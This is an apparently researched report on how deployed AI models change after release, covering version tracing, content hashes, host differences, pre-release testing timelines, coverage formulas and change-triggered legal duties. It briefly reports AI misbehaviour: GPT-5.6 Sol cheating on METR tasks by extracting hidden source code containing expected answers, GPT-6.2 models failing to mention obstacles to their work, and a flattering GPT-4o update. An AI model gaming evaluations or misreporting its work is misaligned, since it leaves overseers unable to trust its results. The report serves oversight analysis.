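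The router and the safety classifiers can also change while the model ID stays the same. When Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, it noted the change in the system card's changelog, so readers could at least see that part of the card was out of date.

Abraham and Bucknall define the hardest question on the scorecard as whether an outsider can use public information to trace an API response back to the evaluation of that snapshot. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 arguably passes by this definition. When they scored the question, however, they also required a way to verify that the served system is identical to the evaluated one. That is a very demanding standard for a large model, because cryptographic proofs of this kind are still slow. Anthropic's zero in the table is fair if the question is about proof, but too harsh if it is only about finding the right document.

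### What a content hash covers

Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each deployment by a content hash. This is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different string. With a 256-bit hash, a common length, the chance that two given files share one by accident is

1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Replicate also keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash of the version tested and request the same one months later. As Abraham and Bucknall argue, this shows that fixed, identifiable versions are technically feasible.

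They go too far when they add that the evaluator can verify that the served version is "bit-identical" to the one tested. An API customer sees the hash that Replicate reports but can't compute one from whatever is running on Replicate's servers. The hash would still help someone with access to the files, such as a government inspector. A developer could keep its weights secret but print their hash in the system card and return it with every API response. An inspector could later recompute the hash and catch a false claim.

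A hash of the weights also leaves out the rest of the system. It would stay the same if the developer rewrote the system prompt, loosened a classifier, cut thinking time or changed the serving software. A hash would not have revealed Claude's three faults in August 2025. Developers could hash their prompts and settings too, but if a router chooses a model for each request, they would also have to record which model answered.

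The hosting companies' scores don't show how unusual Replicate is, because an ordinary fixed version name counted as much as a content hash. Six of the seven hosts, including Replicate, got three points out of four. Only Together AI earned the point for disclosing numerical precision, so the other five must have earned all three remaining points, including the one for fixed version names or content hashes. Groq must also have earned that point, even though it automatically moves requests for some older Llama names to newer models.

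### The same model in different places

Seven of the nine developers also run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for software developers. So a regulator who tests a chatbot can't assume the results apply to an application built on the same developer's API, because the application may use a different snapshot, system prompt or classifier.

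Cloud hosts add further differences:

| What differs | Example from Abraham and Bucknall |
|---|---|
| Safety filters | Azure filters content by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API has no such default filter |
| Precision | Together AI publishes the number format of each model, while the other six hosts do not |
| Retirement | Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later |
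| Retirement | Cohere retired its March 2024 version of Command R on 15 September 2025, but AWS Bedrock kept it until 19 August 2026, 338 days later |

The filters matter most for safety. The same GPT-5 weights could answer a dangerous request through OpenAI's API while Azure blocks it, so a single refusal rate can't describe both services. The retirement dates are weaker evidence, because a model can stay on sale longer without behaving differently. They do mean that Bedrock's customers could keep using a model after its developer stopped offering it directly.

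In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms, but this promise doesn't cover a host's own filters. A model's ID can also differ between services within one company's cloud. According to Anthropic's guide to model IDs, Claude Fable 5.2 has the ID global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2 on one Amazon Bedrock endpoint. AWS's *Available models* describes a separate Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS, that uses Anthropic's IDs unchanged.

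Published scores can also describe more than one model. A chart in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) carries a note that Fable 5 and Sol "are scored as deployed systems with fallbacks". When a safeguard passes a question to a second model, the second model's answer counts towards the score. If this happens to a share f of the questions, the score is

(1 − f) × (main model's score) + f × (fallback's score).

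In a hypothetical case where the main model scores 60, the fallback model scores 50, and the fallback answers 10% of questions, the combined score is 59. If that score later fell to 58, either model could have changed, or a stricter safeguard could be sending 20% of questions to the fallback. The combined score is therefore a poor way to identify a model, although it is a fair guide to what customers get.

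### Terms that may forbid the check

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of service at six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Of the six, only Cohere has an explicit ban, which prohibits using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, which the researchers think could extend to some benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

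There is little evidence that companies enforce such terms against independent researchers. The paper's only case is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Academics have published tests of OpenAI's models since at least 2023. The terms could still deter researchers, especially small groups without lawyers, but nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to do.

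### Comparison with the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. It is the third edition, and Exame still treated it as the current one in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two figures aren't closely comparable because 55 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same.

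Abraham and Bucknall cite the index as showing that disclosure after deployment is one of the weakest areas. This is true of data on how people use the models, where companies averaged 25%, but they averaged 43% on post-deployment monitoring, slightly above the overall average. Monitoring covers things like bug bounties and incident reports. The indicators about updates, which cover changelogs and version rules, are in the release category, where companies averaged 69%.

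Disclosure of updates looks better in the index than in the scorecard because the index gives a point for having a changelog, while the scorecard also assesses the changelog's contents. All 13 companies in the index publish a changelog, though six of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, disclose no versioning protocol. Only two of the scorecard's nine developers mark safety-relevant changes.

The index is stricter than the scorecard on safety testing. Of the eight developers in both studies, Wan and colleagues credit three with testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release, while the scorecard credits six with publishing numerical safety results. Timing explains part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, for example, that Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5. The scorecard also covers later documents, such as those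 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1.

Of the 13 companies, only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk evaluation. At the other 12, even an auditor with the exact snapshot couldn't have rerun the tests as the developer did. IBM also publishes its model's weights, so an auditor can run the model privately and doesn't have to determine which model a provider is serving. The scorecard does not include IBM, the company most likely to have done well.

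### How reliable the scorecard is

The biggest weakness is that only one person did the scoring. The co-author's audit checked whether the evidence justified each score, which is an easier test to pass than an independent second scoring. Wan and colleagues had two people score each indicator independently, and the two disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements (10.6%). At that rate, a second rater would have disagreed on about three of the 29 questions for each developer. The gaps between OpenAI (23), Cohere (22) and Anthropic (20) are therefore too small to support a ranking, but the 15-point gap between OpenAI and Meta probably reflects a real difference.

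The paper also has some errors that an audit should have caught:

- It gives two different counts of the developers that document changes in behaviour, one in words and another in the code beside it, so neither is safe to use.
- It lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage, but elsewhere treats names from that generation as fixed, which is what Anthropic says they are.
- It divides the average score by 37, although the percentages for Cohere and AI21 imply a maximum of 35 for developers without a comparable chatbot. Averaging the nine percentages gives 45.0%, so this makes little difference.

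None of these errors affects the main finding that no developer offers outsiders a way to verify what it serves. The researchers also checked that finding more thoroughly than the others. For every question on which all nine developers scored zero, they searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples.

The finding applies only to what the public can see. Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study, so its low score may reflect limited access as well as limited disclosure. Developers may also give governments or hired evaluators a private way to confirm which version they are testing. That could be enough for those evaluators, but customers and independent researchers would still have to trust the developer.

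## How do update intervals compare with the time outside evaluation takes?

Even if outsiders could match every safety evaluation to the system a developer serves, the developer might replace that system before the results came out. OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new top model about every ten or eleven weeks. Outside testers typically get one to three weeks with a model before its release, and some results come out only after a newer model has replaced the one tested.

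### How long testers get before a release

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, both test models before release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed by April 2026. They include these:

| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
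|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | AISI | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
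| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The GPT-5 entry agrees with the tester's own report, in which METR wrote that it received access four weeks before release.

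The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close. It began on 10 July, 20 weekdays before the model's release on 7 August, but METR spent only three weeks on the evaluation, and it's unclear whether its access lasted until the release.

According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testers with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo a first version 12 days before launch, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have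 taken a long time to develop.

It is hard to tell whether developers have cut testing time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, and testers had access to versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before launch. But those periods cover whole testing programmes, so they can't be compared with one team's access. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell sharply between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to show a trend.

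### A simple measure of coverage

Suppose a version is a developer's newest top model for T days, and the results of an outside evaluation appear L days after its release. People can consult the results for this share of the T days:

covered share = max(0, 1 − L/T).

Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top models came out 65 days apart on average. With T = 65:

| Results appear after | Covered share |
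|---|---|
| 14 days | 78% |
| 30 days | 54% |
| 90 days | 0% |

Access before release makes L smaller. If testers start A days before release and need W days to test and publish, then

L = max(0, W − A).

If testers start a 28-day evaluation on release day, they have its results for the last 57% of the 65-day interval. Starting a week earlier raises the share to 68%, and starting four weeks earlier raises it to 100%.

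However, testers who get access before release often get an early version of the model. OpenAI has let outsiders test "early model checkpoints" since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the results don't describe the version the developer deploys. Testers then have to choose between getting results late and risking that they tested the wrong version.

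### How quickly METR's results have appeared

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why measuring it takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes about a day, but the software or the tasks often break, and several people then have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

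METR also logs the date on which it adds each result to its chart. Comparing those dates with the release dates given earlier shows how much of each top model's time METR covered:

| Model | Days from release to result | Days as newest top model | Covered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 87 | 55% |
| o3 | 0 | 113 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 111 | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 97 | 100% |
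| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 93 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 73 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 84 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 70 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 236 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 49 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No result by 2 Sep 2026 | 54 or fewer | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | No result by 2 Sep 2026 | 77 | 0% |

The median delay was about 30 days among the ten models with a result. Average coverage fell from 89% for the four models released by August 2025 to 37% for the eight released after that. Faster releases are only part of the reason. METR also published more slowly, with three of the first four results appearing within a day of release and none of the later ones appearing that quickly. METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and the table leaves out top models that the log doesn't mention.

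METR's broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026, 78 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra first appeared in this update, it came after the model's 75 days as OpenAI's newest had ended. METR could hardly have finished its usual process for GPT-6.2 Astra in three days without early access.

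A result can also appear in time and still not be much use. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the general release, and OpenAI had given it the final version to test. The coverage measure would give this a perfect score. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating:

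| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement.

Academic publication is slower still. Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected answers from hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024 and released a preprint later that year. They presented the paper at a conference in April 2025, at least seven months after collecting the data. On a 65-day cycle, at least three new versions of a model would have come out before the peer-reviewed results did. The preprint was available sooner, but readers had to judge it before peer review was complete.

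### The chance that nothing has changed

The coverage measure assumes that a model stays the same until its successor arrives, but developers also make in-place updates. If changes occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of no change within t days is

e^(−rt).

Earlier counts of changes give very different values:

| System | Changes counted | No change in 30 days | No change in 90 days |
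|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, all settings | 5 in 82 days | 16% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, one setting | At most 2 in 82 days | 48% or more | 11% or more |
| 53 API endpoints tested through text alone | 8 in 3.3 endpoint-years | 82% | 55% |
| 189 API endpoints tested through log probabilities | 37 in 42.8 endpoint-years | 93% | 81% |

These rates describe different systems and kinds of change. The GPT-5.2 figures include every change OpenAI listed, however small, during an unusually busy period, while the log-probability study counted only large shifts in output, mostly at hosting companies. The 81% therefore shouldn't reassure ChatGPT users, nor should the 16% worry a business that uses a dated snapshot.

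The formula works fairly well for the 189 endpoints, which Chauvin and colleagues watched for an average of 83 days each. It predicts that 82% would show no change in that time, and 160 of them (85%) showed none. For GPT-5.2 it is only a rough guide, because the model's changes came in a burst, two of them on consecutive days.

The delay and the rate of change can be combined. If testers evaluate the version released on day 0 and publish on day L, the expected share of the T days in which the results are available and the system is still unchanged is

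(e^(−rL) − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

With T = 65 and L = 14, coverage is 78% if nothing changes. It falls to 72% if changes occur at the rate for the 189 endpoints, and to 10% if they occur at the rate for the whole GPT-5.2 family.

That 10% is too pessimistic, because not every change invalidates an evaluation. Faster serving with the same weights shouldn't alter what a model knows about biology. A more conversational system prompt could easily affect a test of flattery, but is less likely to affect a test of whether the model can write malware. Of GPT-5.2's five changes, probably only the one on 10 February involved new weights. If so, for an evaluation that depends only on the weights, the chance of no relevant change in 30 days is about 69%, compared with 16% if all five changes count.

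Results can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

### Does fast updating outrun oversight?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A useful outside evaluation takes weeks.
2. Developers change their systems faster than that.
3. An evaluation of one version is poor evidence about the next.
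4. Outside evaluation is an important check on the harm these systems can do.

If all four are true, people mostly use systems that nobody outside the developer has adequately checked.

Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is good evidence that new kinds of test take weeks. Repeating existing tests can be much quicker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on real tasks from her organisation, Epoch AI, and found that neither met its standard for employees. Her report was online by 18 November, a day after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch.

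Outsiders can keep up if they test only top-tier releases, because the ten weeks between them is long enough for METR's usual process or for the EU code's 20 business days. The claim that developers change their systems faster than outsiders can test them is more plausible for in-place updates to ChatGPT, and for an evaluator who tries to test every model. OpenAI released a new text model every 15 days on average between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released one every 22 days between June and November. Together they released one about every nine days, so a single team that needed two weeks per model would fall further behind with each release.

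Outside evaluation is only one of several checks. Developers run their own tests, and users exposed most of the known faults described earlier. Finishing outside evaluations sooner would help, but it wouldn't turn them into oversight. METR wrote that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight".

The main disagreement is about whether an old evaluation is much use for judging a new version. People who favour frequent updates have several replies about this and about the benefits of speed.

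### Small steps and old evidence

If each version differs only slightly from the last, most of what testers learned about the old one should still be true. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that outside testers might need only basic access for a minor update, but need deeper access to the model and more information about it after a large jump in capability.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives the reply some support. Although its own measurement had failed, METR used the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of existing ones at software and research tasks. But METR could not have predicted from earlier models how often this one would cheat, so trends seem to be more useful for predicting a new model's capabilities than its behavior.

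GPT-6.2 Astra is another example. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model was very intelligent but bad at working out what users wanted, a problem he had thought was in the past. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits OpenAI's admission that, in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work.

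The risk that a finding no longer holds also grows with each release. OpenAI released seven top-tier successors to GPT-5 by November 2026. If each had a 90% chance of leaving a particular finding about GPT-5 valid, the chance that the finding still held after all seven would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. An evaluator can reasonably skip a full test after one small update, but can't keep skipping tests indefinitely.

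### Frequent releases and large jumps

Frequent releases should mean that each new model is only a little more capable than the last. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a developer that releases a model every 65 days increases the time horizon by about 45% per release, compared with eightfold for a developer that releases one model a year. Problems that first appear after the smaller increase are likely to be less dangerous and easier to trace.

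This works only if developers release their best models soon after training them. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that Anthropic's staff were using a model considerably better than Mythos 5.

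*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when internal models are counted alongside public ones. A steady series of public releases can therefore hide a growing gap between the models the public uses and those the developer has. If the developer then released its strongest model, the jump in capability could be large despite the frequent earlier releases.

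### Urgent fixes

Some changes can't wait for an outside evaluation. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days. If the withdrawal had first required 20 business days of outside testing, users would have had that version for about four weeks longer.

This is a good argument against making developers wait before every change, but it applies to few updates. Only three of the 18 in-place changes that OpenAI listed between July 2024 and August 2026 reversed an earlier one. Of the five changes to GPT-5.2, one repaired a fault. The other four adjusted the model's tone or shortened its thinking time, and OpenAI could have delayed them without putting anyone at risk.

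Restoring an old version is less risky than deploying a new fix, because testers may already have evaluated the old version. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's repair of one fault in Claude exposed another. A sensible compromise would let developers deploy an urgent fix immediately and have outsiders test it afterwards.

### Automated testing

Automation could shorten the time outside evaluation takes and make it practical to test every version. Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap log-probability monitoring to decide when to start a fuller investigation, so that evaluators spend time only on systems that have changed. The monitoring would work for many APIs, but not yet for consumer apps.

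Evaluations that use existing benchmarks are also quick. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* appeared within a week of the model's release and used 37 benchmarks to measure how well the model handles problems without writing out its reasoning. However, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. A benchmark with a near-perfect score can't show how much better the model is, so the estimate became less reliable.

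Evaluators have to keep making harder tests, which is difficult to automate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, and METR now needs much longer ones. Measuring how long people take on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive. In METR's November update, models tried to design new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful.

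Automatic scoring also limits what evaluators can measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in most real work. METR similarly reports on its time horizons page that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Scoring also caused the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on what METR counted as cheating. Automation makes it much easier to repeat a good test, but so far it has done little to speed up the design of new tests or to settle what the results mean.

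### Evaluating companies instead of models

Evaluators could also assess each developer as a whole periodically, instead of trying to keep up with each model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to do this, using capability tests of the developer's most advanced models, evidence from real-world use and information from the company. Findings about how a company monitors its systems or decides what to release should stay relevant for longer than a score for one version.

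Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, slightly longer than the median gap between its top-tier releases. A test of a single model that took that long would usually be published after the model had been replaced. But the researchers were studying how much AI had sped up the company's research, so a new release during those weeks didn't make their work obsolete.

They also saw far more than an outside tester with API access could, but their readers did not get to see as much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. This could remove much of the delay before testing starts, but METR's access still depends on company policy.

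OpenAI had some control over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as well. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not led it to change any conclusions.

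## What do laws and proposals require when a deployed model changes?

Outside evaluators mostly depend on developers for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Laws can make this cooperation mandatory, and several now require developers to act when a model changes. All of them cover new flagship models, but they mostly let the developer decide whether a change to a model that keeps its name is big enough for the requirements to apply.

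| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the developer must do | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | A new model, or a change that materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable | Assess the risks and write or update a report for the EU's AI Office | Before release, if the change is deliberate | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
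| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar | Undergo an audit | Every year | Audits from 2028 |

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires companies that train a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

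SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to report. The developer must then comply with that framework. One company could count any new weights, and another only a jump in dangerous capabilities.

A developer can also rewrite its definition. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. This rule seems to allow a company to narrow its definition, release an update without a report the next day, and explain the new definition four weeks later.

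The report only has to give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement. The report doesn't have to identify the exact snapshot, so a developer could comply fully without showing that the model it evaluated is the one it serves. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025, would probably not appear in the summary of those risks.

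New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and has the same trigger for a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers can then face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

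Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law does not cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models. California's definition likewise covers only companies that train models. Most of the unexplained changes that outside monitors have found occurred at companies that host open-weight models, so the laws leave them out. For example, a host could cut the precision of a model's weights without having to report it in either state.

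At least one developer, Anthropic, supports the principle. When it announced its SB 53 framework, it argued that companies should update system cards when they substantially modify a model. It is hard to decide which modifications are substantial. Both state laws could change, because the Trump administration wants one federal law to replace differing state rules.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

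The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. In the Transparency chapter, which covers the documentation duty, signatories commit to keeping model documentation current (AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). The Safety and Security chapter has more demanding rules on updates (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do.

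If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring the whole process before a significant update as well as before a new model. But the developer does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still applies, so small updates require much less work.

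The deadline is looser for accidental changes, where the developer should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. When Anthropic's router began sending Claude requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a rule like this would not have required Anthropic to do anything until it knew about the fault.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as no riskier than one already judged safe. OpenAI and Anthropic usually release a new top model after about ten or eleven weeks, so a report on a new model will often come before the six-month update is due. The six-month rule matters more for Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro was its newest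 top model for 236 days from 19 February 2026. Unless an exception applied, an update would have been due around 19 August.

A developer must send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and gets a shorter interim report without delay. If OpenAI's change to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 had required an updated report, and OpenAI had approved the report that day, the full extension could have delayed the final version until 10 March, a week after OpenAI replaced that model. Until then, the AI Office would have had the interim report, with the reasons for going ahead with the change, but not the detailed evidence.

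The public may see much less than the regulator. According to Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, developers must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could therefore tell the regulator about an update but not its users, and still comply with the Code.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less than a third. The guidelines also count everything the original developer does to a model after a large pretraining run as part of the life of that same model, so a new product name doesn't necessarily mean a new model under EU law.

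### Three changes under each rule

To compare the rules, take three kinds of change that OpenAI has made:

- A new flagship, such as GPT-6 Astra.
- A post-training update under the same name, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025.
- A change to a system prompt or router, such as GPT-5.2 Instant's new personality in January 2026, or the end of automatic switching to a reasoning model in September 2026.

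The table assumes that each change affects a model large enough for the rule to cover and that the developer has signed the Code.

| Rule | New flagship | Post-training update, same name | System prompt or router |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation duty | Caught | Caught, but the Act sets no size threshold | Unclear, because the duty concerns the model |
| Code, Safety and Security chapter | Caught | Caught only if it materially undermines the risk case | Unclear, and a change of tone almost certainly escapes |
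| Commission's compute threshold | Not relevant to a developer's own model | Not relevant, and too small in most cases if another company does it | Not caught |
| SB 53 | Caught | Depends on the developer's own definition | Unclear, but probably not caught unless the developer's definition includes it |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Caught | Unclear: "substantially modified" | Unclear, but probably not caught |
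| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit |

The Illinois row shows only when an auditor would next come, not whether the auditor would examine the change.

The Code is hardest to apply to prompts and routers because it covers models, not AI systems, but also requires developers to consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when people use the model. The Model Report has to include the system prompt, and versions with different tools or safeguards count as different versions of a model. A new prompt that made a model more willing to help with cyberattacks would probably require an update, but GPT-5.2's friendlier personality would not, and a regulator for catastrophic risks seems to have little reason to spend time on it.

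The gap is partly deliberate, because these rules exist to prevent disasters, while most of the known in-place updates caused flattery, forgetfulness or shorter thinking. But an outsider can't tell a harmless prompt change from a dangerous one if developers disclose neither.

### A separate trigger for each kind of change

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace "material change" and similar phrases with three triggers, each with its own duty:

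| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A modified system prompt, classifier, retrieval system (which looks up information for the model), router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

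The component trigger would add the most to current law. It would have covered the new personality, the end of automatic switching, and OpenAI's deliberate cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. OpenAI explained the first of those cuts 25 days after making it. With a 15-day reporting period, chosen here only for illustration, the entry would have been due on 25 January 2026, ten days before OpenAI published its explanation.

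The other triggers depend heavily on the tests. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so a capability trigger based on its existing tests might have missed the GPT-4o update. A drift trigger could have caught it, but only if the fixed prompts included requests for reassurance or approval. Neither trigger would have caught Anthropic's misrouting fault early on, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In a set of 1,000 prompts, about eight would have gone to the wrong server, and some of the answers to those prompts would have looked normal.

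Abraham and Bucknall link the capability trigger to Article 55 of the AI Act and to a possible change of status under Article 25. The link to Article 55 makes sense because it contains the duty to evaluate advanced models, but the link to Article 25 is doubtful because that article defines who counts as the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants.

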